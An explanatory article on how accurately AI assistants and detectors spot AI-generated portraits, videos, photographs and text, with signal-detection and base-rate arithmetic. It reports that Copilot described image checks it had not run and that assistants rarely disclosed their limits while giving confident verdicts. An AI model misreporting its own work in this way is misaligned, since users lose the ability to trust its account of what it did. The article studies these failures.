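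Unlike a classifier, an assistant has no fixed threshold. The point at which it switches from "human" to "AI" can move with the wording of the question, any examples in the prompt and the version of the model. Researchers can sometimes recover a score. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to "llm" and "human" at the start of its answer to produce a number between 0 and 1, on which the tester can set a threshold. Chat apps don't show these probabilities. Their users get a verdict and some reasons, and the reasons may make the verdict sound better founded than it is.

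In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs points out that a language model has no memory of having generated a text and has to judge it like any other. The same is true of images, unless the assistant can check for a hidden watermark, as Gemini can for images made by Google's AI. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a viral picture of a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges. Google's AI search mode called the picture authentic, although its creator had made it with Google's image generator.

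### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults on the same portraits

The most thorough test on images comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They took 70 photographs of faces from a public collection and had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each recreate every one. Setting aside four faces for practice left 198 portraits, of which 66 were real photographs and 132 were AI versions.

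In an earlier study, 1,667 adults each judged 20 portraits from this collection, one at a time. Half of the portraits were real. They were right 85% of the time on average, from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. The participants were online volunteers, and more than three quarters were under 40, so a representative sample of adults would probably have done worse.

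The researchers then gave the task to 19 vision-language models, which can read images as well as text. The models first saw four labelled practice images, as the people had. For each portrait, they had to answer "REAL" or "AI", state their confidence from 0 to 100 and give a one-sentence reason. They received no file names or metadata. The researchers scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on real photographs and their accuracy on AI images.

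Fourteen of the models were tested in June 2026, and none scored clearly higher than people in their twenties. Five newly released models were tested four weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five, scored 92.8%, clearly higher than people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI image but scored only 88.6%, because it labelled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI-generated.

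More expensive models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8, a flagship model, scored 64%, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.7%. The scores may be somewhat inflated, because all the portraits had been on the web since August 2025 and some models may have trained on them.

### Separating ability from bias

A detector can do badly because it can't tell real images from AI images, or because it favours one answer too much. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each fault. Suppose each image produces some level of suspicion in the observer, and the levels for real and AI images form two bell curves of equal width. *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and it measures how well the observer can tell the two kinds of image apart. The observer answers "AI" whenever the suspicion passes a certain point. The *criterion*,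 c, is the distance of that point from the midpoint between the curves, and it measures response bias.

Both numbers follow from the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f:

d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½ × [z(s) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the observer can't tell AI content from real content. A negative c means the observer leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means it leans towards "real".

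GPT-5.6 Sol caught 115 of the 132 AI images and flagged 1 of the 66 real ones. Kim and colleagues add half an item to each count, because a perfect score would otherwise make d′ infinite. The adjusted rates are 86.8% and 2.2%, with z values of 1.12 and −2.01. This gives a d′ of 3.13 and a c of 0.44.

Here are five of the models on their first pass, with the adults for comparison:

| Observer | Real photos flagged | AI images caught | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
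|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.7% | 100% | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 78.8% | 87.1% | 2.42 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.2% | 96.2% | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% | 1.11 | +1.45 |
| All adults | 14.3% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 0.87 to 2.33, by age group | about 0 |

People of every age had a criterion close to zero, meaning they didn't lean towards either answer, although older people were worse at telling the images apart. The models' criteria ranged from −1.10 to +1.45. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of all images, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly all of them as real. Their d′ values are similar, so most of the difference in their behavior is bias.

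Claude Fable 5 had the highest d′ but lost that advantage because of its bias. If the bell-curve model is right, moving its criterion to zero would give it a balanced accuracy of nearly 96%, compared with about 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who sees only the word "AI" can't make that adjustment.

Another way to reduce the effect of bias is to show a model one real and one AI image together and ask which is which. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) did this in *Beyond Generation* with six older assistants and images from seven generators. GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 82.5% of pairs overall, and in up to 97.9% for individual generators. An assistant with the same ability would score lower on single images, and someone checking a suspicious profile picture usually has only one. In the bell-curve model, 82.5% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, which gives about 75% on single images even with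 no bias.

### What a flag from each leader is worth

The score from a single run depends partly on which practice images the model is given, so Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different ones. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9%. These averages alone give little reason to choose one over the other.

A flag from GPT-5.6 Sol is much more likely to be right than one from Claude Fable 5. If 5% of 10,000 portraits are AI-made and both models have the error rates from their first pass, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly flags about 436 of the 500 AI images and wrongly flags about 144 of the 9,500 real ones, so its flags are right about 75% of the time. Claude Fable 5 catches all 500 AI images, including the 64 or so that GPT-5.6 Sol misses, but it also flags about 2,159 real photographs, so its flags are right about 19% of the time.

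These percentages are rough because the test had only 66 real photographs. One false flag in 66 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 8%, so the 75% could be anywhere from 36% to 94%. The range for Claude Fable 5 is 13% to 27%. Its first pass was also its worst. To average 91.9% balanced accuracy, it must have flagged at most about 16% of real photographs on average over the other five passes. At 16%, and still with no misses, about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

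Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest balanced accuracy of the 19 models, but at the same base rate its flags would be right about 39% of the time, twice as often as Claude Fable 5's. It flags content as AI so rarely that it raises few false flags. This comparison also rests on a single false flag, but it shows why ranking models by accuracy is a poor way to decide which models' flags to believe.

More computation may help. When the researchers set GPT-5.6 Sol to its maximum reasoning effort, it flagged none of the 66 real photographs and its balanced accuracy rose to 94.3%. With a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be about 4.5%.

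### Verdicts that change between runs

On average, 25.7% of a model's verdicts changed at least once over the six passes. Claude Fable 5's verdicts changed least often, at 11.4%, and those of GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model related to GPT-5.6 Sol, changed most often, at 36.7%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy fell to 84.5% with one set of practice images.

The "one in four" figure overstates how often a user who asks twice would see the verdict change, because it counts any change across six passes. Between the first pass and a pass with new practice images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 6.8% of images and GPT-5.5 on 11.4%. The researchers also reran the original prompt unchanged to see how much of this came from the practice images. In that rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its verdicts and GPT-5.5 changed 9.1%. Most of GPT-5.5's changes were therefore run-to-run noise,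 while most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's came from the new practice images.

Ordinary users don't supply labelled examples, but they word their questions differently, and Kim and colleagues didn't test the effect of wording in the main experiment. Anyone who keeps asking until the answer is "AI" will also wrongly label human work as AI more often than the measured rate suggests.

### Stated confidence and stated reasons

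Most of the June models were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick's average stated confidence was 87.5%, but its balanced accuracy was 58.3%. The July models were much better. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, and its confidence averaged 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. For Claude Fable 5, the difference was 9.3 points. These differences are useful for deciding which answers to check first, but some wrong answers still come with high confidence.

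As with any detector, this calibration holds only for the mix of items tested. Claude Fable 5's average confidence was about 83%, but at a 5% base rate only 19% of its flags would be right.

The models also gave 3,738 one-sentence reasons for their answers. The researchers had another model, which wasn't told which images were real, sort the reasons into 15 categories of visual cue. They then checked whether answers that mentioned a cue were more likely to be right. The most common cue, excessive smoothness, appeared in about half of the reasons. Answers that mentioned it were right 24 percentage points more often than average on AI images, but 78 points less often on real photographs. Answers that called an image "natural" showed the opposite pattern. A model that answers "AI" usually describes the face as too smooth, whether or not it is AI-made, so the description mostly repeats the verdict.

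Some cues were associated with more accurate verdicts. "AI" verdicts that mentioned smoothness were right 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't, and "REAL" verdicts that mentioned skin texture were right 26 points more often. This may be partly because the better models mention these cues more often. Of the people, 49% said they had relied partly on intuition, but almost none of the models' explanations mentioned guessing, so a reader can't tell from an explanation's tone whether it is based on a guess or an observation.

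### Field tests on news videos and photographs

Journalists have tested assistants on material closer to what people ask about. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard's analysts made 20 videos of false news events with OpenAI's video generator Sora and removed the visible watermark with a free tool. They then uploaded each video to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated".

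When the watermark was removed, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95% of its 40 answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. Declining to answer also counted as a failure, although it misleads a user much less than calling the video real. ChatGPT mentioned its limits in only 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. When the watermark was visible, Gemini made no errors, ChatGPT failed 7.5% of the time and Grok 30%. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

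OpenAI's head of product communications, Niko Felix, told NewsGuard that "ChatGPT does not have the ability to determine whether content is AI-generated." Felix didn't explain why ChatGPT seldom tells users this. Google said it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the opposite test in 2025, using only real pictures. Its researchers gave seven chatbots ten press photographs of news events and asked whether each was real, who took it, where and when (CJR, *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*). Only 14 of 280 answers got the place, date and photographer all correct. That figure measures research skill and is weak evidence about detection, since an assistant can recognize a real photograph without knowing who took it.

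Every model called at least one real photograph AI-made, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because it hadn't found the picture in any reputable outlet. Most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and searched for that description, which is a poor way to find a particular image. Some also described checks they hadn't run. Copilot claimed to have extracted camera data and run several reverse image searches on a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, then placed the scene at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

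Starting in February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about the claims in each fact-check just before publishing it. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Several models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published its article. Many other errors had nothing to do with AI generation, such as saying that a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

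The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that can't open a link may never see the picture. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the charity's articles were already online for Gemini to find. Full Fact had seen models correct their answers by citing those articles. So the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day, when people most needed to know.

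### Why testing only fakes or only real items isn't enough

NewsGuard's test measured only the miss rate, so an assistant that called every video AI-made would have scored perfectly. An assistant that called every photograph real would have passed the Tow Center's authenticity question. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of the AI portraits but also flagged two thirds of the real photographs, an error that a test using only AI portraits would not have shown.

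The formulas for d′ and c show what is missing. Adding them up gives

z(s) = d′/2 − c

A test that uses only fakes measures s, which isn't enough to determine both d′ and c. ChatGPT flagged 7.5% of the Sora videos, and z(7.5%) is −1.44. An assistant with no ability to discriminate (d′ = 0) would get this result if it said "AI" for 7.5% of all videos. So would one that discriminates about as well as a young adult does with portraits (d′ = 2.4) but has a very high threshold for saying "AI" (c = 2.64). The first assistant would also flag 7.5% of authentic videos, so its flags would be no evidence of a fake. The second would flag about one authentic video in 16,000, so its flags would be very strong evidence.

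Either way, a user should take little reassurance from ChatGPT failing to flag a video like these. Because NewsGuard tested only fakes, its results can't show how often ChatGPT flags real videos. The Tow Center's false flags can't supply that figure, because the two groups tested different models on different media. NewsGuard could have tested this by adding 20 real news clips and asking the same two questions.

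### Essays, short answers and code

Early studies found that assistants judging text leaned strongly towards calling it AI-written. In *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?*, Burger, Talley and Trotter (2025) tested the web versions of three assistants on 25 human-written passages and on AI-written answers to typical coursework questions. The human passages were about computing and came from textbooks, papers and teaching materials written before 2020. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 22 of the 25 as AI-written, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 8 and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 7.

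All three caught at least 92% of ordinary AI answers from each source, but they also flagged many human texts. GPT-4 Turbo caught 97% of the AI answers overall and flagged 88% of the human texts, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If 10% of submissions were AI-made, a flag from GPT-4 Turbo would raise the probability that a given submission was AI-made from 10% to 11%. A flag from either of the others would raise it to a little over 25%.

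AI text was also easy to disguise. When the researchers told Gemini to write informally and avoid sounding like AI, GPT-4 Turbo caught none of the 25 resulting texts and Gemini caught only one. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence did little to distinguish its correct answers from its errors, averaging 89.9% when it was right and 89.1% when it was wrong.

The way a teacher phrases the question can affect a chat assistant's verdict as much as the text does. For *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, Leinonen and Denny (2026) collected student work from a first-year programming course in New Zealand and had GPT-4o answer the same exercises. They then asked a language model how likely it was that AI had written each answer and, separately, asked for a yes or no. They repeated each question ten times.

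| Exercise and author | Average likelihood of AI | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, students | 69% | 17% |
| Reflection, AI | 87% | 64% |
| Short answer, students | 74% | 67% |
| Short answer, AI | 69% | 30% |
| First program, students | 60% | 1% |
| First program, AI | 80% | 5% |

A teacher who asked for a percentage would suspect the typical student reflection, even though a yes-or-no question would usually clear it. The percentages are badly calibrated, but they still usually rank plain AI reflections above student ones. Leinonen and Denny's effect sizes correspond to an AUC of 0.92 for these reflections. The AUC dropped to 0.57, close to chance, when the AI was prompted to write with typos and informal language.

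The model did worse than chance on one-sentence answers. Its AUC was 0.42 for plain AI answers and 0.20 for AI answers with typos, so it tended to rate students' answers as more AI-like than the AI's. Adding beginners' mistakes to AI-written code disguised it less effectively than typos disguised the answers, and in one of the two programming exercises the mistakes made the code easier to detect.

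### Text results for the models of late 2026

These text studies used models that are now obsolete. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same prompt and a sample of 860 documents. They asked each model for its main observations first and then for the share of the prose that AI had written, and they counted a share of at least 0.5 as a flag. Accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

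The researchers also ran ten models on a much larger collection. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram's latest detector. It wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram's detector flagged none. The finding that general-purpose models have caught up is more credible because one of the researchers works for Pangram. OpenAI's January statement about ChatGPT therefore no longer describes what its newest models can do with English prose. We can't tell from these results whether the newest models are any better with video.

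If 5% of texts are AI-made, a false-positive rate of one in 9,687 means a flag from Gemini 4 Carbon is right 99.8% of the time. The false-positive rate may be higher on new writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram's detector had labelled human. Some of those articles may be AI-made, since nobody verified who wrote them. But if all the flags were false and that 0.5% rate held elsewhere, a flag would be right 91% of the time.

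The choice of model still matters a lot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, flagged about 14% of the human texts in the smaller sample as AI-written. Every model did worse on human writing that AI had rewritten or polished, and even Claude Fable 5.2 recognized only 81% of it. But the benchmark counts any AI-edited text as AI prose, including a set of documents in which the typical edit changed only 2% of the words.

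The reasons these models give are better than those in the portrait test, but they still don't reliably explain how the models reach a verdict. Different models mostly cited the same evidence, and it matched what earlier research had found about AI writing. But in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was too old to be AI-written. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they simply reran the prompt, so the dates had evidently contributed little to the verdicts.

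These figures are for particular models with a particular prompt. Someone who types "did AI write this?" into a chat app is using a different prompt, and perhaps a different model, so may get different error rates. A school that wants to rely on an assistant can choose one model and prompt and test them on essays written before ChatGPT, as it could with any other detector. Testing 300 such essays of average length would cost about $8 at the price Desai and colleagues give for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which is $27 per 1,000 documents.

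## Estimating how common AI-made content is

A user who knows a detector's error rates still needs the base rate to work out how likely a flagged item is to be AI-made. The user can estimate the base rate by running the detector on a large batch of items, but the share flagged differs from the share that is AI-made because the detector flags some authentic items and misses some AI-made ones.

### Correcting the flagged share

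Call the true share of AI-made items p, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. AI-made items contribute p × s to the flagged share q, and authentic items contribute (1 − p) × f:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which takes its name from two researchers who published it for medical screening in 1978.

Suppose the detector in our running example, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, flags 10% of a batch. The formula gives 0.09 / 0.89, so about 10% of the batch is AI-made. The flagged share and the true share match here only because this detector's false flags and misses are equal in number at a base rate of about 9%. If it flags 50% of a batch, the true share is about 55%. If it flags 1.5%, the true share is only about 0.6%, and two thirds of the flags are false.

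If the detector flags 0.5%, the formula gives −0.6%. A negative share is meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. The result is negative either because the batch produced unusually few false flags by chance or because the assumed false-positive rate is too high. Replacing negative results with zero makes the average over many batches too high, because it reduces underestimates without reducing overestimates. Simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) showed this bias when at most 5% of people had the condition and the test's false-positive rate was at least 5%.

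If nobody has measured the sensitivity, assuming it is 100% gives a lower limit for the true share. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) did this in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. One of their two methods uses the adjectives in a set of abstracts to estimate how much of the set AI wrote. For 2020 to 2022, when hardly any authors can have used AI, it attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. They treated these figures as false positive rates, corrected for each separately, and estimated that AI wrote 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers in 2025.

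Their other method was Pangram's detector, which flagged none of the older papers. It flagged 43.3% of the 2025 review abstracts and 23.3% of the others, but 26% and 16% when it read the full papers. Many authors apparently use AI for the abstract and write most of the paper themselves, so the base rate depends on whether you count abstracts or full papers.

### Why rare fakes are hard to count

When AI-made items are rare, the estimate of their share depends mostly on the detector's false-positive rate. For the example detector, an error of one percentage point in that rate moves the estimate by about one point. If the detector flags 10% of a batch, false-positive rates from 0% to 1.5% give estimates from 11.1% down to 9.6%. If it flags 1.5%, the same rates give estimates from 1.7% down to zero.

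*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) discusses a real case with the same flagged share. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. If the false-positive rate were exactly 0.5% and the sensitivity 80%, the true share would be about 1.3%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. But the false-positive rate was estimated from 401 samples without antibodies, two of which tested positive. After allowing for this uncertainty, Gelman and Carpenter got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the true share. The original researchers had reported 2.5% to 4.2%, after adjusting for how their sample differed from the county's population.

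Testing more residents wouldn't have solved the problem. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) explains that the interval never shrinks to zero if the error rates remain uncertain.

The same difficulty arises with AI text on university websites. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English web pages through an open-weight detector from Pangram for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The detector flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages and 1.1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, compared with 1.0% of .edu pages and 9.4% of .com pages from the first half of 2026. If the earlier figures are still the false-positive rates, about half of the recent .edu flags are false, compared with about a tenth of the .com flags. The recent .edu figure also rests on only about 16 flagged pages, which is barely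 enough to show that AI text has become more common on those sites.

### How much of the web is AI-made

Bestvater and colleagues report that 10% of English pages in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, but they did not correct for the detector's errors. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for errors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and estimated that about 24% of pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

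The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken since January 2019 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that Pew also used. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They ran Pangram's open model on every page and Binoculars on the pages that were at least partly in English.

The Pangram model was set to flag 1% of human-written English texts in a benchmark. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. These flags were almost certainly errors, because Pangram's commercial detector checked 1,593 of the flagged pages and flagged none of them.

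Visokay and colleagues then used a Bayesian model that estimates the base rate and the error rates together, treating each page's true origin as unknown. The old pages mainly determine the false-positive rates, which can differ by language, length and type of site, and labelled collections of AI text help determine the sensitivity. The model finds which combinations of base rates and error rates would plausibly produce the observed flags, and weights each kind of page by how common it is on the web. The best estimate of the base rate for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

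The estimated share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In August 2026 it was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com pages, 14.6% for .org pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages.

The interval is too narrow, because it assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once after 2021. When the researchers let those rates drift gradually in a pilot analysis, the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and this version fitted the data about as well. A rise in flags could come from more AI text or from more false flags, and nobody has a large sample of recent web pages of known origin to tell which. It would be surprising if the detectors had become that much worse on human writing within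 a few years, so a share in the low twenties is still the best guess.

Binoculars does little to settle this. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that the Pangram model flagged.

Pew's figure is much lower partly because Pew included pages with very little text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages if they had included such pages. Pew also flagged far fewer old pages, which suggests it used a stricter threshold.

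### Choosing a reference class

An item's date can matter more than anything else about it. Pew's detector flagged 10% of all English pages in the July 2026 snapshot, but over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Someone judging a new page should start from the second figure, because recent pages are the better *reference class*, the group of items from which a user takes the base rate.

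Estimates also depend on the unit counted. In the admissions archive, GPTZero's detector gave its high-confidence "AI" label to at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025, and from virtually none before ChatGPT. The figure was 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for domestic ones. Isley and colleagues consider the overall figure an underestimate, because detectors like this one are set to avoid false accusations and so miss more AI-written essays. If the detector caught 90% of the applicants who submitted AI-written essays, the true share would be about 62%.

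But each applicant submitted five essays. In 2023 and 2024, applicants with at least one flagged essay had an average of 2.32 flagged. If that was still true in 2025, the detector flagged only about 26% of essays, so an admissions officer judging a single essay should start from an estimate closer to 26% than to 56%.

Newspapers show how much the base rate can vary within one industry. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 online articles from summer 2025 through Pangram's detector. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, or about 9% together. The researchers didn't correct these figures for detector errors, but the correction would probably be small. The same detector flagged fewer than 1% of 44,803 opinion pieces that three national papers published between August 2022 and September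 2025, so its false-positive rate on professional journalism is unlikely to be much higher than that.

The table shows the flagged share for different groups of articles. The last column shows how often the running detector's flags would be right if that share were the true base rate:

| Reference class | Share flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| News articles in three national papers | 0.7% | 39% |
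| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% | 61% |
| Opinion pieces in the same three national papers | 4.5% | 81% |
| All articles | 9.1% | 90% |
| Articles in languages other than English | 31% | 98% |
| Weather reports from one publisher, Advance Publications | 81% | 99.7% |

A narrow class usually fits the item better, but there may be too little data on it for a reliable estimate. A weather report in a small Spanish-language paper belongs to several of these classes, and nobody has published a rate for the combination. It is sensible to start with the rate for the narrowest class that has enough items for a usable estimate, then adjust it up or down for anything else known about the item.

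It is safest to define the reference class by facts the detector doesn't use, such as the date, publisher and type of author, rather than by the style of the text, which the detector has already taken into account.

### Suspicion and double counting

AI-made essays are probably more common among the essays that teachers run through a detector than among all student essays, because many teachers check an essay when something about it already looks wrong. Even a perfect estimate for all student essays wouldn't give the base rate for the checked ones. If AI-made essays are k times as likely as authentic ones to be checked, the odds that a checked essay is AI-made are k times the odds for all student essays.

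Isley and colleagues' experiment with admissions officers gives a rough idea of k. Five officers rated essays, about half of which were probably AI-written, on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Of the essays they placed on the AI side, GPTZero's detector classified 67.8% as AI-generated. Because the sample was roughly balanced, the officers' suspicion multiplied the odds that an essay was AI-written by about 67.8 / 32.2, or 2.1, which makes it real but weak evidence.

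Suppose 1% of the essays in a school are AI-made. If the detector in the running example flags a randomly chosen essay, the flag is right 48% of the time. If a teacher already suspects an essay because it sounds like a chatbot, the base rate for such essays is about 2.1%, and a flag raises the probability to 66%. The teacher may then count the chatbot-like sound as further evidence, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 again and gives 80%. This is too high because the 2.1% base rate already accounts for the suspicion.

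To avoid this, the teacher can start from the rate for all essays and treat the suspicion as evidence, or start from the rate for suspicious essays and not count the suspicion again.

Counting a teacher's suspicion even once can overstate the evidence if people and detectors react to the same features. Bestvater and colleagues list em dashes and words such as "delve" among the habits of AI models, but some people write that way too. In the extreme case, every authentic essay that the detector flags also looks suspicious to the teacher. Among 10,000 essays, the detector would then make 99 false flags, all on suspicious-looking essays, and 90 correct flags, about 61 of them on suspicious-looking essays if the officers' results apply. A flag on a suspicious-looking essay would be right only 38% of the time, less often than a flag on a random essay. The real effect is probably smaller, and a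 school can measure it by testing the detector on old essays that teachers find suspicious.

People also check content for reasons other than suspicion. Students run essays they wrote themselves through a detector before handing them in, and most of these essays are presumably authentic. Fact-checkers choose claims that may be false, but a false claim often comes with a real photograph from somewhere else.

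### Working with a range

Often nobody knows the base rate. Starting from 50% is itself an assumption that AI-made items are as common as authentic ones, and it makes the example detector's flags look 99% reliable. It is better to calculate the result for both the lowest and highest plausible base rates.

If a teacher thinks that between 5% and 30% of essays are AI-made, an essay flagged by the detector in the running example has an 83% to 97% probability of being AI-made. With a detector that has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, that probability is between 50% and 89%, so the teacher needs to find out more about the base rate before relying on a flag.

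The calculation can also be run backwards to find the base rate a detector needs. For a flag to be right 95% of the time, the odds after the test must be 19 to 1. With the detector in the running example, the odds before the test must be at least 19/90, which is a base rate of about 17%. The teacher therefore needs only a reason to think that more than about one essay in six is AI-made, not an exact figure.

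### What a chat assistant can learn from the conversation

A chat assistant can learn a lot about the right reference class by asking the user when the item appeared, where it came from, who is supposed to have made it and what language it was first written in. For example, an essay reliably dated before ChatGPT's release was almost certainly written by a person.

The assistant can also ask why the user is checking this particular item. The base rate for the class applies when a teacher checks every essay, but a higher one applies when the teacher picked out an essay because it looked odd. If the teacher picked it because another detector had flagged it, the flag has already raised the probability that it is AI-made. The flag may still be wrong, especially if the teacher ran the whole class's essays through that detector.

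Users sometimes say they are sure that a text is AI-made. If that certainty comes from reading the text, the assistant shouldn't treat it as evidence independent of its own reading, but a student's admission would be new evidence.

The assistant usually can't verify any of these answers. It also can't tell from one conversation how many similar items are AI-made, and it rarely finds out whether its earlier verdicts were right. The company that runs it may be able to count flags across many conversations and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula, using a false-positive rate measured on the kinds of authentic items that users submit. This would estimate the base rate among submitted items, which determines how often the assistant's flags are right. It would not give the base rate for all essays or photographs, because users choose what to submit. Gelman and Carpenter note a similar problem with volunteers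 for medical tests, where correcting for who chose to take part requires strong assumptions.

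## What changes when AI-made content becomes rarer or more common

Base rates go out of date. The share of web pages containing AI text has recently grown by about eight percentage points a year, and the share of AI-made essays in a class can jump when take-home assignments replace supervised ones.

A *prevalence shift* is a change in the proportion of essays that are AI-made, when AI-made and authentic essays each look the same as before. *Drift* is a change in the essays themselves, for example because students switch to a new model or pick up chatbots' habits of phrasing. A prevalence shift changes how often a detector's verdicts are right but not its sensitivity or false-positive rate, so a teacher who knows the new base rate can correct for it with one line of arithmetic. Drift can change the error rates too, and correcting for it usually requires testing the detector on new essays.

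### Correcting a stated probability for a new mix

Suppose a vendor calibrated a detector's probabilities on equal numbers of AI-made and authentic essays. By Bayes' rule, the odds it states for an essay are the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the text times the prior odds in the vendor's collection. In a class with a different base rate, the correct odds are the same likelihood ratio times the prior odds in that class. Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

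correct odds = stated odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, and the old prior odds were 1 to 1. If 5% of the essays in the class are AI-made, the new prior odds are 1 to 19, so the correct odds are 49/19, or about 2.6, which is a probability of 72%. At a base rate of 1%, they are 49/99, which is 33%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score calibrated on a balanced set | 1% AI-made | 5% AI-made | 20% AI-made | 80% AI-made |
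|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 31% |
| 90% | 8% | 32% | 69% | 97% |
| 98% | 33% | 72% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 98% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

When fakes are rare, small differences between high scores matter a lot. If a detector's scores were calibrated on an even mix of fake and authentic items, then at a 1% base rate a score of 98% means a 33% chance that the item is fake, and a score of 99.9% means a 91% chance. To check that the 99.9% score is accurate, a vendor needs thousands of items with that score, because only one in a thousand of them should be authentic.

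This formula works only if the items within each class look the same in the new data as in the old, as Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) explain in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their example is a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then used on patients who are mostly healthy. The formula also needs a calibrated probability as input, so it doesn't apply to Turnitin's percentage or to a raw score.

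### What goes wrong if nobody corrects

The example detector's flags are right only about half the time when 1% of items are AI-made, and its passes are right only about half the time when 90% are. Overall accuracy hides both problems. It is about 94.5% when half the items are AI-made, but rises to 98.9% at a base rate of 1%, where flags are least reliable, and is still 90.9% at a base rate of 90%, where passes are least reliable.

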